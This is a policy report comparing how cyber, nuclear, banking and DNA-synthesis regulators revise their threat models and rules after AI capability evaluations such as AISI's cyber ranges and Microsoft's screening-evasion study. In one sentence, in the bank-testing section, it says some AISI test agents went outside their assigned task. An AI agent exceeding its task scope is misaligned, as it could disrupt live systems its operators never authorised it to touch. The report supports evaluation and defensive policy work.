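If the share of flaws that are exploited holds at 1.4%, attackers would exploit about 1,400 out of 100,000, compared with fewer than 700 out of the 2025 total. Defenders would then face at least twice as many exploited flaws as in the previous year, so the share alone gives operators little reassurance that AI hasn't made attackers more dangerous. The count also includes only exploitation that somebody noticed, and it may rise as investigators discover older attacks.

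No one knows in advance which flaws will make up the 1.4%. A rule triggered only by a listing in the KEV catalog would always take effect after someone had already been attacked. CISA partly avoids this problem by applying the three-day deadline to any exposed, automatable flaw that gives an attacker total control, even if no one has exploited it yet. The drawback is that agencies will rush to fix many flaws that attackers would never have used.

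#### Operational technology

Some federal agencies run dams and other industrial systems, so the directive also applies to OT. Because patches can disrupt such equipment, NIST's OT security guidance recommends layered protections and careful change management, which a three-day deadline makes difficult.

The matrix is less strict on OT than the three-day deadline suggests. A controller that isn't reachable from the internet meets one fewer criterion, and if attackers haven't used the flaw and can't automate the exploit, the agency will usually have time to plan. Old equipment connected to the internet is harder to deal with. The agency should probably disconnect it before testing the patch, because a permanent connection is the larger danger.

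A private utility could use the matrix without adopting its deadlines. The engineer at the invented water company could rank flaws by the four criteria, using CISA's free answers for three of them, and deal with the contractor's internet connection first. This would take an afternoon or two and require no new rule. A company with one engineer may benefit as much from knowing that most patches can wait as from knowing which few are urgent.

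### The classified benchmark since August

An official told Axios that the White House finished the voluntary framework by its deadline at the start of August (*White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors*, 2026). The White House chose not to publish the framework, although the order requires secrecy for the benchmark, which must be classified, and not for the framework. Companies at an August meeting could read the final copy but couldn't scan or photograph it.

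Public knowledge of the framework's contents comes from people who were briefed on it. According to Axios' *Scoop* (2026), published on August 4, the framework covers closed models with state-of-the-art capabilities and national security risks, but it defines neither condition clearly. During the 30-day review, the models would stay in high-security environments with detailed logs of who used them. Officials encouraged companies to submit versions as close as possible to the ones they planned to release. That would avoid repeating the confusion over Mythos Preview, whose April and May test results came from different versions.

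The definition was still no clearer a month later. One source told Axios' *Scoop* (September 9, 2026) that the government was in effect telling companies they would know a frontier model when they made one. If that is accurate, the threshold in practice depends at least as much on conversations between officials and developers as on test scores.

The framework doesn't cover open-weight models, which is a serious gap for infrastructure. A utility has at least as much reason to worry about an open model such as Kimi K3, which has completed AISI's corporate range, as about a closed model whose developer can cut off abusive customers. The omission is understandable, since the government can't ask a Chinese developer for 30 days' notice or withdraw a model that people have already downloaded.

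It is also unclear how much testing has taken place. On August 27, NSA's deputy director, Tim Kosiba, said that the agency wanted access to "all the models" and was talking to developers, but he didn't say which companies were taking part. Defense One noted that his remarks didn't establish that the program was fully running or that any company had submitted a model through it. As of early December, no known public document named a designated model, not even GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI placed in its highest category of cyber risk.

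#### The dispute over secrecy

Critics have called for the framework to be published. Hale (2026), in *Federal agencies sued amid allegations Trump admin could be using AI framework*, reported that agencies had been sued for not disclosing it. Stan (2026), in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage*, described a coalition from the left and right that wanted it published, and noted that the White House had largely left open-source developers out of the preview. CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026) reported that the framework was still unpublished on September 10. Conner (2026) found the same on October 13 in *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration’s New De Facto AI*.

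There are good reasons to keep the tests themselves secret. Developers could train their models on published tasks, which would make the scores meaningless, and a list of attacks that worked against a realistic power system would help real attackers. Neither reason justifies keeping secret the definition of a covered model or the fact that a model has met it.

The Federation of American Scientists objects that the NSA director oversees both the threshold and the decision on whether a model has crossed it, with no outside check. It proposes that federally funded research centers with secure facilities, such as MIT Lincoln Laboratory, assess the evaluation standards, and that NIST help publish criteria for trusted partners. Tech Policy Press' *Five questions the US government should answer* suggests keeping the tests classified but publishing a simple screen, based on computing power or capability,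 so that developers know when to expect a review.

Either change would help developers more than utilities. A standards committee would need to be told, even if only in one unclassified sentence, what a designated model can do to systems like those in its sector. NIST's testing center, CAISI, could write such sentences, but in June officials reportedly told it to pause its public reports while agencies carried out the order (Gizmodo, *White House Defangs AI Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*). NIST published its assessment of Kimi K3 with AISI the following month, so the pause was either brief or incomplete. Kimi K3 is an open-weight model, which the secret framework would not have covered.

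## Nuclear plants and banks, where the threat description is a separate document

No one is required to tell utilities the results of the classified federal benchmark. Operators of US nuclear plants, by contrast, receive a partly secret description of attackers and must defend against it. In Britain and the European Union, large banks hire specialists to study current attackers and then break into the bank using the same methods. Both arrangements keep the description of the attacker separate from the rule, so regulators can update one without rewriting the other.

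By July 2026, British and European financial authorities were citing AISI's evaluations, but outsiders can't tell whether American nuclear regulators have used them.

### The attacker a nuclear plant must defeat

The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) licenses American reactors. Its description of the attacker, called the design basis threat, has been part of federal regulations since 1979, according to its *Frequently Asked Questions About NRC's Design Basis Threat Final Rule*. Power plants must be able to stop saboteurs who want to release radiation. A separate description covers thieves and applies to fuel facilities that hold weapons-usable material.

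The general description of the threat is public, in the Code of Federal Regulations' *Purpose and scope* (10 CFR 73.1). It lists well-trained attackers who are willing to die, insiders who help them, vehicle bombs and a cyberattack. It doesn't give the number of attackers, the size of the bomb or the skill of the hackers.

Those details are in adversary characteristics documents, as the Nuclear Regulatory Commission explained in its proposed rule *Design Basis Threat* (2005). The documents contain classified material and safeguards information, a category of security details that only people with a need to know may see.

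| Layer | Who can read it | What it takes to change |
|---|---|---|
| 10 CFR 73.1, the general description | Anyone | A proposed rule, public comments and a vote by the commissioners |
| Adversary characteristics documents | Officials and plant staff with authorized access | A staff review and the commissioners' approval, without a new rule if the change fits the general description |
| Orders to plants | Anyone can see that an order exists, but not its sensitive details | A decision by the commissioners, without a new rule |
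| Guides on how to comply | Anyone, or only authorized readers, depending on the guide | A staff revision, often after comments on a draft |

The guides describe methods that Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) staff will accept. In March 2022, the NRC asked for comments on a draft of one such guide, *Guidance for the Application of Radiological Sabotage Design-Basis Threat*. Several guides and rules refer to the same design-basis threat, including an NRC draft for plants licensed under its newer Part 53 rules.

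To keep the threat description current, NRC analysts read intelligence reports about terrorists and judge which of the abilities described could threaten an American plant. They send recommendations to the commissioners, who decide. The Government Accountability Office's *Nuclear Power Plants*, a 2006 audit, found that the analysts based their judgments on abilities that terrorists had demonstrated. A cyber range result is hard to use in this method, as it is in NERC's likelihood scores.

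The commissioners can also set the design basis threat below the strongest attacker the analysts identify. The NRC described its 2003 version as the "largest reasonable threat" that a private guard force should have to face under existing law, according to the Congressional Research Service (2008). The design basis threat is therefore partly a judgment about what a private company should have to pay for.

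### How the threat changed after September 2001

The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) ordered interim security measures in February 2002, five months after the September 11 attacks. It ordered plants to defend against a stronger design basis threat on April 29, 2003, almost 20 months after the attacks. Plants then rewrote their security plans, and the NRC finished approving them on October 29, 2004, a little over three years after the attacks. Among other changes, plants added patrols and strengthened their guard forces.

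The NRC revised the public rule later still, after Congress directed it to do so in the Energy Policy Act of 2005. It published a proposal that November. The NRC's *Commission Voting Record* (2007) shows that four commissioners approved the final text in January 2007, while a fifth, Gregory Jaczko, disapproved of part of it. The NRC published the final rule, *Design Basis Threat* (2007), in March, five and a half years after the attacks. The rule applied requirements like those in the 2003 orders to plants generally, so the public commented on a threat that plants had already prepared for.

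An order saves the time that public comments take, but the NRC still has to decide what to put in it. GAO judged the process generally logical, but found that some changes weren't clearly linked to an analysis of the terrorist threat. The NRC's analysts had asked the nuclear industry for feedback on a draft, and the industry objected to certain weapons in it. The analysts then changed some of their recommendations. NRC officials attributed the changes to further study of the intelligence, but it looked to GAO as if the industry's view of what was feasible had influenced the description of the attacker.

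### The cyber rule and AI-enabled attackers

In 2009, the NRC adopted a separate rule for computers at nuclear plants, 10 CFR 73.54. Operators must provide high assurance that they can protect their digital systems against cyberattacks "up to and including the design basis threat", a phrase the NRC repeated in *Cyber Security Event Notifications* (2015). The rule covers systems for safety, security and emergency response, and supporting equipment whose failure would affect them. Each operator needs an NRC-approved cybersecurity plan.

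Pawar, Lawrence and colleagues, who work for security and consulting firms, describe two further layers beneath the rule, an NRC guide called RG 5.71 and an industry template called NEI 08-09. Utility Dive reported that the NRC revised RG 5.71 in February 2023, 13 years after issuing it. That revision came too early to reflect the 2026 evaluations, and if the next one takes as long, it will appear in 2036.

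The NRC doesn't need a new rule to address AI-enabled attackers. The general description in its public rules lists a cyberattack but doesn't specify the attacker's skill, so the commissioners could raise the assumed skill level in the protected documents. A change made there in 2025 or 2026 would not appear in the public rules, so it is unclear from those rules whether plants must now prepare for an attacker with a capable AI agent.

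Plant operators can act on an evaluation in the meantime, because 10 CFR 73.54 requires them to evaluate and manage cyber risks. They also start from a better position than the invented water company, because American reactors generally let data flow only outward from their most important control systems, while AISI's ranges give the model a working connection to its targets. This one-way flow is a better reason for calm than the age of the equipment, but it depends on operators controlling every laptop and memory stick that staff bring inside.

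AI also makes it harder to decide who should pay for defenses. Under 10 CFR 50.13, reactor operators don't have to provide defenses specifically against attacks by a foreign government or other enemy of the United States. That division of responsibility made sense when only states could carry out the most sophisticated attacks. If AI gives a criminal group the same abilities, the commissioners may have to either raise plants' costs or leave a gap between the attacks plants must stop and those the government can stop for them.

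### Break-in tests at banks

Nuclear plants have to face a mock armed attack at least once every three years. Large banks undergo a digital equivalent called threat-led penetration testing. A test runs roughly as follows:

1. The bank and its supervisor decide which services matter most, such as payments.
2. A threat intelligence firm studies who might attack those services and how.
3. The firm's findings become scenarios for the test.
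4. A team of hired hackers, the red team, tries to carry out the scenarios on the bank's live systems.
5. The bank fixes the weaknesses, and its supervisor follows up.

The standard for a security test can stay the same for years while the simulated attacker changes each time. Britain's CBEST program takes this approach to testing the most important banks, insurers and market infrastructure. For each test, an intelligence firm must choose attackers and scenarios that are both plausible and severe. The Bank of England's *2025 CBEST thematic* (2025) reviewed 13 tests, which most often simulated skilled state hackers, organized criminals and malicious insiders. The Bank already listed AI-driven automation among the techniques of highly capable attackers.

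The red teams succeeded with 469 individual tactics, about 36 per test, and the common weaknesses included unpatched systems and poorly stored passwords. An AI agent would therefore probably not be the first intruder to get into many of these firms. By testing a new scenario, they would learn more about how quickly they can spot and remove an intruder.

#### The European tests

The European Central Bank (ECB) publishes a similar method, the *TIBER-EU framework* (2025). The legal requirement comes from the Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA), an EU regulation that has applied since January 2025. In its guide for large banks, the ECB (2025) notes that only DORA and its technical standards are binding and that they take precedence over TIBER-EU. The ECB can therefore revise its advice on how to test without a change in the law.

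DORA requires selected firms to undergo a threat-led penetration test at least every three years, according to Regulation Tomorrow's *ECB issues TIBER-EU SSM implementation guide*. The red team must attack for at least 12 weeks, and its report is due four weeks later, according to *DORA Article 26* on DORA TLPT, an unofficial reference site. The same site's *Threat-Led Penetration Testing, explained* gives January 17, 2028, as the deadline for the first round.

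A bank that has not yet had its first test could therefore wait 21 months after the announcement of Mythos Preview before it faces a scenario that reflects the model. A bank that finished a test in March 2026 might wait until March 2029. If banks' tests are spread evenly across the three-year cycle, banks will wait an average of 18 months after a new capability appears for their next test.

#### What a new scenario might change

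Suppose a red team tested a regional bank in 2025. The intelligence firm assumed that criminals would trick the help desk into resetting a password and then need three weeks to reach the payment system, because few of them knew how to move between networks. The bank reviewed unusual logins every Monday and caught the red team in the second week.

For the next test, the firm reads AISI's 2026 results and assumes that the same criminals now have an AI agent that works through the night. The red team starts on a Tuesday and reaches the payment system in two days. The Monday review would come too late to catch this, so the bank has to check logins continuously, and its supervisor will want to know when those checks have started. Neither the new threat description nor the change in monitoring needed a committee vote.

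Unlike AISI's published ranges, this kind of test has defenders who respond. But a real AI agent released on live payment systems could stop payments if it went outside its task, as some of AISI's agents did. A red team could get much of the benefit by having people imitate an agent's speed, at least until testers can contain agents better.

### What financial authorities did after Mythos Preview

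Within days of Anthropic's April announcement, Bank of England governor Andrew Bailey said the company may have "found a way to crack the whole cyber risk world open" (Insurance Journal, 2026). Bailey also chairs the Financial Stability Board (FSB), which coordinates financial rules for the G20 economies. In May, Reuters' *Anthropic to brief global financial watchdog on cyber flaws exposed by Mythos* (2026) relayed a Financial Times report that Anthropic would brief FSB members at Bailey's request.

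| Date in 2026 | Body | Action |
|---|---|---|
| May 15 | Bank of England, Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) and UK Treasury | Joint statement telling firms to prepare for AI-driven attacks |
| June | Cross Market Operational Resilience Group, a British forum of firms and authorities | Guidance for firms |
| July 7 | ECB | Letter asking large banks for action plans by October 31 |
| July 7 | European Systemic Risk Board | Public warning and a report on frontier AI |
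| July 9 | Bank of England | Letter to Parliament on how AI changes the scenarios firms should prepare for |
| August | FSB | Letter to G20 finance ministers and central bank governors |

#### Whether expectations changed

The British authorities issued their statement less than six weeks after the announcement (date from Regulation Tomorrow's *BoE, FCA and HM Treasury publish joint statement on frontier AI models*, 2026). They told firms to fix flaws faster, manage risks from suppliers, and make sure boards understand the danger. But they did not intend to introduce new expectations, according to a footnote in the Financial Conduct Authority's *FCA, Bank of England and Treasury joint statement on frontier AI models*.

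Firms may still face a higher standard. British rules require them to prepare for "severe but plausible" disruption, and which disruptions are plausible depends on what attackers can do. On July 7, the Bank of England said in its *Financial Stability Report* (2026) that AI "may move the bar" for these scenarios. Two days later, Bailey (2026) told the chair of Parliament's Treasury Committee in *Letter from the Governor to Dame Meg Hillier* that AI raises the bar. The letter cites AISI's evaluation of GPT-5.5. A recovery plan that satisfied a supervisor in 2025 may therefore fall short in 2027 under the same rule.

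The ECB was more direct. Frank Elderson, vice-chair of its supervisory board, warned banks that lacking access to Mythos was no excuse for slow patching, according to The Next Web's *ECB tells eurozone banks to tighten cyber-security*. Then in July the board's chair, Buch (2026), in *Addressing AI-enabled cybersecurity threats*, asked each large bank for a plan with concrete measures, resources and deadlines. DORA's requirements stayed the same, but the plan was due less than seven months after Mythos Preview was announced. To free up staff, the ECB postponed its yearly IT risk questionnaire from September 2026 to February 2027.

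The Financial Stability Board (FSB) can only make recommendations. In June it opened a consultation on twelve practices for using AI responsibly, one of which covers cyber risk and draws on recent experience with frontier models. In the *FSB Chair's letter to G20 Finance Ministers and Central Bank Governors* (Financial Stability Board, 2026), Bailey warned that AI may change the speed, scale and economics of cyber risk. He asked authorities to support the safe release of models and firms to make sure they can recover from attacks.

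#### Whether the threat model changed

The clearest use of an AI evaluation to revise a threat model comes from the European Systemic Risk Board (ESRB), which monitors risks to the EU's financial system. *Addressing frontier AI models with cyber capabilities from a financial stability perspective* (2026) cites results from AISI's corporate range, The Last Ones, as evidence. Models from the end of 2025 completed an average of about 11 of the range's 32 steps, while the newest could finish it. The ESRB concluded that AI substantially lowers the threshold for being a qualified threat to a financial institution and significantly enlarges the pool of potential attackers.

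In June the ESRB rated systemic cyber risk "severe", up from "elevated" in March, according to its press release, *Frontier AI models could strain cyber resilience in the financial system* (2026). The ESRB's formal warning describes frontier AI models as able to carry out fully automated attacks on complex systems, a stronger claim than AISI's tests on an undefended network support. Bailey read the same kind of evidence more carefully, writing that success in a simulation does not by itself show that models could reliably attack well-defended targets. Bailey's reading is better for a large bank that monitors its network around the clock, but a small lender with two security staff may be more like the simulated network.

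#### Whether test scenarios changed

Before Mythos Preview appeared, the Bank of England had already promised to add AI scenarios to its cyber and operational tests. In his July letter, Bailey traces the promise to *Response to TSC inquiry report on AI in financial services*, which deputy governor Breeden (2026) sent to the committee on April 1, six days before Anthropic's announcement. Mythos Preview seems to have changed the emphasis of this work. By July the Bank wanted its tests to put more weight on attacks that hit many firms at once, disruption through shared suppliers, and very short response times.

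That month, UK Finance (2026), the banks' trade body, reported that the Bank was considering AI scenarios for CBEST and for STAR-FS, a related scheme open to more firms. In its warning, the European Systemic Risk Board (2026) likewise promised only to consider whether testing frameworks should reflect AI. So as of July, the authorities had described plans for tests but no finished scenarios. Individual intelligence firms may already have described AI-enabled attackers in their scenarios, since they can do so without a change to the framework, but the scenarios for particular banks are confidential.

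CBEST also tests one firm at a time, so it is poorly suited to one of the Bank's main worries, an attack on software that dozens of firms share. The Bank's system-wide stress tests are better suited to that. The Bank is also considering whether critical services need stronger means of recovery, such as rebuilding systems from scratch in an isolated environment or switching to a stand-in facility that provides a minimum service. Either could cost firms far more than another test.

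The Bank planned to consult on its cyber risk rules, and that consultation may turn some of these ideas into requirements. Its September article on using AI for defense, *Frontier AI* (2026), again set no new expectations.

### Speed, cost and public scrutiny

Financial supervisors moved faster than the NRC did after 2001, but the comparison is too favorable to them because an action plan is a promise to strengthen defenses, while the 2004 security plans committed nuclear plants to defend against a specified, stronger attacker. The NRC also issued its first interim order in five months.

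| | Nuclear plants | Banks |
|---|---|---|
| Speed | Almost 20 months to a new threat order after September 2001, and just over three years to approved plans | Under six weeks to the British statement, under seven months to European action plans, up to three years to the next European test |
| Secrecy | The general threat is public and the details are not | General findings are public, while scenarios and results for each firm are not |
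| Accountability | Commissioners vote on the threat, and Congress and GAO can examine their work | Supervisors oversee the tests and answer to legislators |
| Cost to the operator | Guards, patrols and protected equipment that the plant must keep up permanently | Intelligence and red team fees, then repairs that depend on what the test finds |

The cost of a bank's test is easier to control, because a bank with good defenses may have little to repair. A stronger design basis threat can require every nuclear plant to add protection, including plants that no one has ever attacked. The nuclear industry therefore has a strong reason to argue over each detail of the attacker's description, and it can do so in private.

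In 2006 Danielle Brian of the Project On Government Oversight, a watchdog group, told Congress that GAO's audit had confirmed the nuclear industry's "inappropriate influence" over the threat description (*Testimony of POGO's Danielle Brian before House Subcommittee on National Security*). She also criticized excessive government secrecy. If officials weaken a threat description in private, residents near a plant can't object and may not even know.

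The NRC replies that publishing the details would show attackers exactly how much force a plant can withstand. It also changed its process. According to the Government Accountability Office, the NRC's threat analysts now give senior managers an initial assessment before anyone asks the industry for its views, and a different branch is the first to evaluate the industry's feedback. Congress can send auditors who have access to the secret material, as it did in 2006.

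Bailey gave a similar reason for keeping bank tests confidential. Information about an individual firm's defenses is supervisory and can't be made public, so the Bank reports its findings in aggregate. This prevents both customers and criminals from learning which bank failed a test. The Treasury Committee can question the governor in public, and it presses for action. In April it criticized the UK Treasury for not committing to bring major AI and cloud companies under a regime for critical suppliers by the end of 2026. By July 9, Bailey expected the Treasury to name the first suppliers within days.

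These replies justify hiding the number of attackers, the weapons and the weak points of a particular bank, but not whether a regulator has considered public evidence, such as the result that an AI model has completed a simulated attack on an industrial plant. The NRC could announce that it had reviewed this result, and say whether it had changed the cyber part of the design basis threat, without telling an attacker anything useful about a reactor.

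## DNA synthesis screening after an AI test exposed a gap

Secrecy also shaped how companies that make DNA to order responded when a Microsoft test in October 2023 showed that their screening software could miss some dangerous proteins redesigned with AI. The software's developers had the first fixes in place within about two weeks, without a new law or standard. The US government was far slower to update its rules for the same screening. A May 2025 executive order gave the White House science office 90 days to revise them, but the new version took 18 months.

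### What suppliers screen for

A scientist who wants to study a protein often orders the DNA that encodes it from a supplier. Nearly all orders are for legitimate work, such as vaccines and diagnostics, but a few of the sequences, known as sequences of concern, could help someone make a toxin or a pathogen.

*Evaluating AI-assisted customer verification for synthetic nucleic acid screening* describes two checks that suppliers in the International Gene Synthesis Consortium (IGSC), a trade group, have committed to. Software compares each order with a database of known hazards, and the supplier then checks whether the customer has a legitimate reason to order anything the software flags. The second check is necessary because legitimate research often uses sequences from dangerous pathogens. Many suppliers outside the group do neither check, largely because of the cost.

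*The Evolution of the United States Nucleic Acid Screening Policies* (2026) traces the official guidance. The US government first published voluntary guidance in 2010 and finished revising it in 2023. The industry updated its own standards in 2017. The White House Office of Science and Technology Policy (OSTP) then gave the guidance some force with its *Framework for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening* (2024), which required researchers with federal life sciences funding to buy synthetic DNA only from suppliers that followed the framework.

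The international standard ISO 20688-2 covers the production and quality control of synthetic genes, including biosecurity. ISO normally reviews its standards every five years. *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point* (Hopkins, 2026) recommends aligning American requirements with ISO standards, which would help suppliers that sell in several countries.

The 2024 framework let suppliers choose their own screening software. According to the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security, it also called for them to check orders against regularly updated databases. A developer could therefore improve a screening program without a change to the framework.

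### From the first test to publication

Eric Horvitz, Microsoft's chief scientific officer, and Bruce Wittmann, a scientist at the company, were preparing a case study for a workshop on AI and biosecurity. They asked two large DNA suppliers, Twist Bioscience and Integrated DNA Technologies, to run AI-redesigned versions of a known toxin through their screening software. According to Microsoft's *The Paraphrase Project*, the software did not detect the redesigned versions.

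Horvitz and Wittmann shared their report with a few trusted contacts, some in government. A biosecurity lead at the White House science office called the finding the first "zero day" in AI and biosecurity, borrowing the term for a software flaw that defenders don't yet know about. The National Security Council's biosecurity lead at the time advised them not to distribute the report, according to The Tech (2025), MIT's student newspaper.

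Microsoft's security staff suggested handling the problem the way software companies handle a serious flaw. A small emergency team would keep the details private, build a fix, and tell everyone else once it was ready. The team grew to include three developers of screening software, the two suppliers, and the International Biosecurity and Biosafety Initiative for Science (IBBIS), a nonprofit. Team members gave most of the dates below in a Microsoft Research podcast.

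| Step | Date | Time since the discovery |
|---|---|---|
| Horvitz and Wittmann find the gap and write a first report | October 2023 | – |
| Developers patch the major screening programs | October or November 2023 | One to two weeks |
| The team tells the IGSC's members | About July 2024 | About 9 months |
| The team publishes a preprint | December 2024 | About 14 months |
| *Science* publishes the study | October 2, 2025 | About 2 years |

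The first patches dealt with the toxin in the original test, and the team then had to find out whether the patches worked for other proteins. But Wittmann said the team spent most of the two years deciding what it could responsibly publish.

The secrecy probably had a drawback, because suppliers that used software from outside the project had no particular reason to update it until the team briefed the IGSC in July 2024. At that briefing, members learned of the problem and received a ready-made solution. There are no public figures on how many members installed it, or how soon.

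### Detection before and after the patches

For the larger test, the team chose 72 proteins of concern and generated tens of thousands of redesigned versions. It ran them through four screening tools before and after the patches. Before the patches, results varied widely, and in some cases a tool flagged hardly any of the versions most likely to work. Wittmann, Alexanian and colleagues reported in *Toward AI-Resilient Screening of Nucleic Acid Synthesis Orders* that the patched tools detected an average of 97% of the versions most likely to work.

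That is a large improvement, but 97% is an average over four tools, so a supplier using the weakest one had less protection. The team used a computer to predict which proteins were "most likely to work" and didn't make them, so the study doesn't show how many would have been dangerous.

Two later studies are mostly reassuring. In a laboratory study with harmless proteins, researchers found evidence that current design tools may not be good enough to produce proteins that both work and get past the updated software. *The limits of sequence-based biosecurity screening tools* (Wittmann, Wheeler and colleagues, 2026) then describes a harder test of the four patched tools. Two did well without further changes. The other two needed upgrades, one because it missed too many hazards and the other because it raised too many false alarms. Suppliers have to investigate false alarms, so frequent ones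 make screening more expensive.

The researchers still expect this kind of software to become less effective as design tools improve, and its likely successors aren't ready for use. James Diggans of Twist, who chairs the IGSC's board, wants to repeat the study every six months. That seems about right to me, because the AI tools it tested were already two years old when it came out, and a single good result in 2025 is weak evidence of how the software will handle the design tools of 2027.

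### Who can see the data

*Science*'s peer reviewers asked for some of the sensitive details the team had left out. The team and IBBIS worked out a compromise, which the journal accepted. They sorted the sensitive data and code into three tiers by their potential for misuse. Researchers apply to IBBIS for access, usually by showing that they belong to a recognized institution and have a reason to use the material. IBBIS gives rejected applicants its reasons, and they can reply.

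This arrangement lets other screening developers check the results and improve their own products, which they couldn't do if the data were classified. No similar arrangement is publicly known for the federal hacking benchmark, so utility engineers have no obvious way to apply for access to its results.

### The official framework, 15 months late

President Trump's Executive Order 14292 of May 5, 2025 gave the science office 90 days, until early August, to revise or replace the 2024 framework. The order also called for proposals within 180 days for legislation on research without federal funding. In July, the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation welcomed the call for legislation in its *Recommendations to OSTP for Gene Synthesis Screening Framework* (2025) and urged the science office to approach Congress sooner.

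The deadline passed without a new framework. The health department's page on the old framework, ASPR's *2024 OSTP Framework for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening*, carried a notice that an update would follow once a replacement was available. In June 2026, the Office of Senator Ossoff (2026) asked the science office whether agencies were considering tighter rules and what authority they needed from Congress. FAI's *In Support of Mandatory Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening and Recordkeeping* (2026) describes an open letter from the same month calling for mandatory screening. The heads of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Microsoft AI signed it, as did leaders of American DNA manufacturers. A rule for everyone would help companies that pay for screening, because they have to compete with companies that don't.

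The White House issued the replacement on November 5, 2026. NTI's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?*, from the Nuclear Threat Initiative, a nonprofit, sets out the main changes:

- Researchers with federal life sciences funding must buy synthetic DNA, and the benchtop machines that make it, from approved suppliers.
- Suppliers must screen orders with software that NIST has verified, check their customers, report flagged orders, and keep records for at least eight years.
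- NIST will write the screening standards and try to get past the software itself, so suppliers will no longer just vouch for their own screening.
- Researchers who break the rules can lose their funding at once and be ineligible for more for up to five years.

The health and agriculture departments will keep a public list of approved suppliers, according to *National Policy for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening*, CITI Program's guide for research institutions. The requirements take full effect in October 2027, 29 months after the executive order and four years after Microsoft found the gap. It's unclear how much the Microsoft study influenced the policy, so those four years aren't strictly a revision lag. But NIST's testing targets the same kind of weakness. If NIST finds another gap, it can presumably require developers to close the gap before it verifies their software, without waiting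 for the White House to revise the policy. The policy calls for a review only every four years.

#### What the new policy leaves out

The policy doesn't cover private laboratories or individuals who don't receive federal money. Suppliers that also sell to federally funded customers may decide to screen everyone, but a supplier that sells only to private customers has little reason to. Bills in both houses of Congress, S. 3741 and H.R. 10197, could close this gap. The Nuclear Threat Initiative wants Congress to merge them, have the Commerce Department review the rules every two years, and have NIST test screening software against AI-designed sequences.

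*美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定* (Wang, 2026), a Chinese newspaper's account of *Science*'s reporting, includes reactions from several biosecurity experts. Drew Endy of Stanford called the move from voluntary to verified screening real progress, but doubted that NIST would get enough money for so much work in so little time. Gigi Gronvall of Johns Hopkins pointed out that the policy applies only in the United States and only to new benchtop machines. Machines already in laboratories pose much the same problem as old controllers in a water plant, because their owners can keep using them for years.

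Hopkins is more optimistic about other countries. Foreign suppliers that want to sell to American laboratories will have to meet American requirements, and may then find it easier to screen all their orders. This could well work for large exporters, but it gives suppliers without American customers no reason to change.

### Whether AI gives novices real uplift

The Microsoft study tested screening software and didn't measure uplift. The best direct evidence on uplift in biology is a randomized trial reported in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong et al., 2026). Language models had beaten experts on written tests of biological knowledge and troubleshooting, but those tests don't measure whether a beginner can do the work by hand. The trial had 153 novices work in a laboratory. Those with help from mid-2025 models were not significantly more likely to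 complete a core set of tasks than those without it.

This result is good evidence against assuming that a model with a high benchmark score makes novices dangerous. The researchers registered their plan in advance and had independent judges assess the results, which left little room to pick a convenient outcome. But a trial of this size can miss a modest benefit. If about half the participants complete a task, the difference between two equal groups would have a margin of error of roughly 16 percentage points either way. The models tested are also more than a year old, and their successors are considerably more capable.

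The trial doesn't contradict the Microsoft study either, because Hong and colleagues gave beginners general language models, while Microsoft's scientists were experts using specialized protein-design software. A novice who can't finish basic laboratory work gains little from a design that gets past a supplier's screening. A trained biologist might gain more, but neither study measured how much.

The developers were right to fix the gap without first estimating how likely an attack was. Such an estimate, like the one SaferAI's modelers made for hacking, would have taken months and produced a very wide range. The fix took a couple of weeks and was worth making even if the chance of an attack was small.

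### Why power and industry can't copy the repair

| | DNA synthesis | Power and industry |
|---|---|---|
| Who has to act | A few software developers, then the suppliers that use their products | In the United States, about 1,673 organizations under NERC CIP alone, plus water companies and factories |
| What they have to fix | One kind of program, which does the same job at each supplier | Many kinds of equipment, some of it decades old |
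| What an update can disrupt | Orders, which may wait longer or trigger false alarms | Physical processes, which operators may have to shut down |
| What the trade body can offer | A warning with a fix attached | Usually a warning |

The IGSC's more than 40 members, in 10 countries, already worked together on screening despite being competitors. *How to Secure the DNA Supply Chain*, from the Institute for Progress (IFP), a think tank, adds that a small number of providers and countries dominate the supply of complex synthetic genes. A few people who knew one another could therefore protect a large part of the market. WaterISAC can reach water companies nearly as fast, but it can't send the invented company's engineer a file that secures a twenty-year-old controller.

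The kind of test mattered as much as the structure of the industry. Microsoft tested the defense itself, so developers learned exactly which software had failed and could rerun the test to check a patch. Cooling Tower tests the attacker's abilities. A utility can't tell from a completed run which of its own protections would fail, and it can't repeat the run on its own network after making a change. In an evaluation closer to Microsoft's, testers would have an AI agent attack a widely used remote access gateway, tell the manufacturer privately what got through, and test the gateway again after the fix. Project Glasswing did something similar for browsers and other common software. Utilities would still have to install each patch, which is the slow step on industrial systems.

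The voluntary repair also had a weakness that a binding rule could fix. The developers could update their software in two weeks because they didn't need anyone's permission, but they couldn't make other companies use it, and better software doesn't help at a supplier that doesn't screen. The Institute for Progress estimates that about 80% of commercial suppliers would have to screen their orders to reduce the risk meaningfully, and concludes that two decades of voluntary measures haven't achieved enough coverage.

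## How an evaluation result could be made to trigger a revision

The repair of DNA screening software was fast but voluntary. A binding rule requires every operator it covers to comply, but it usually takes effect several years later. A trigger could shorten that delay. It is set in advance and requires a named body to review or change a standard when a specified result occurs, such as an AI model completing a simulated attack on an industrial plant. No publicly known infrastructure standard contains a trigger tied to an AI evaluation.

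### The revision lags compared

The table compares the revision lags, counted from the first evidence to the compliance date.

| Case | First evidence | First official response | Binding change | Compliance date | Who had the power to act | Revision lag |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Action plans for large euro-area banks | April 2026 | By July 2026 | None, only a supervisor's letter | October 31, 2026 | European Central Bank | Just under 7 months |
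| Federal patching rule, BOD 26-04 | April 2026 | June 2026 | June 2026 | December 7, 2026 | CISA | 8 months |
| Nuclear plants' stronger attacker | September 2001 | February 2002 | April 2003 | October 2004 | The NRC's commissioners | 38 months |
| US DNA screening policy | October 2023 | May 2025 | November 2026 | October 2027 | White House | 48 months |
| Low-impact grid systems, CIP-003-11 | October 2022 | October 2022 | March 2026 | July 2028 or July 2029 | NERC, its industry voters and FERC | 69 or 81 months |
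| Grid rules for data centers | July 2024 | September 2025 | Awaiting FERC | Not set | NERC, its industry voters and FERC | 29 months so far |
| Attacker grades in IEC 62443 | May 2026 | None known | None | None | ISA and IEC committees | 7 months so far |

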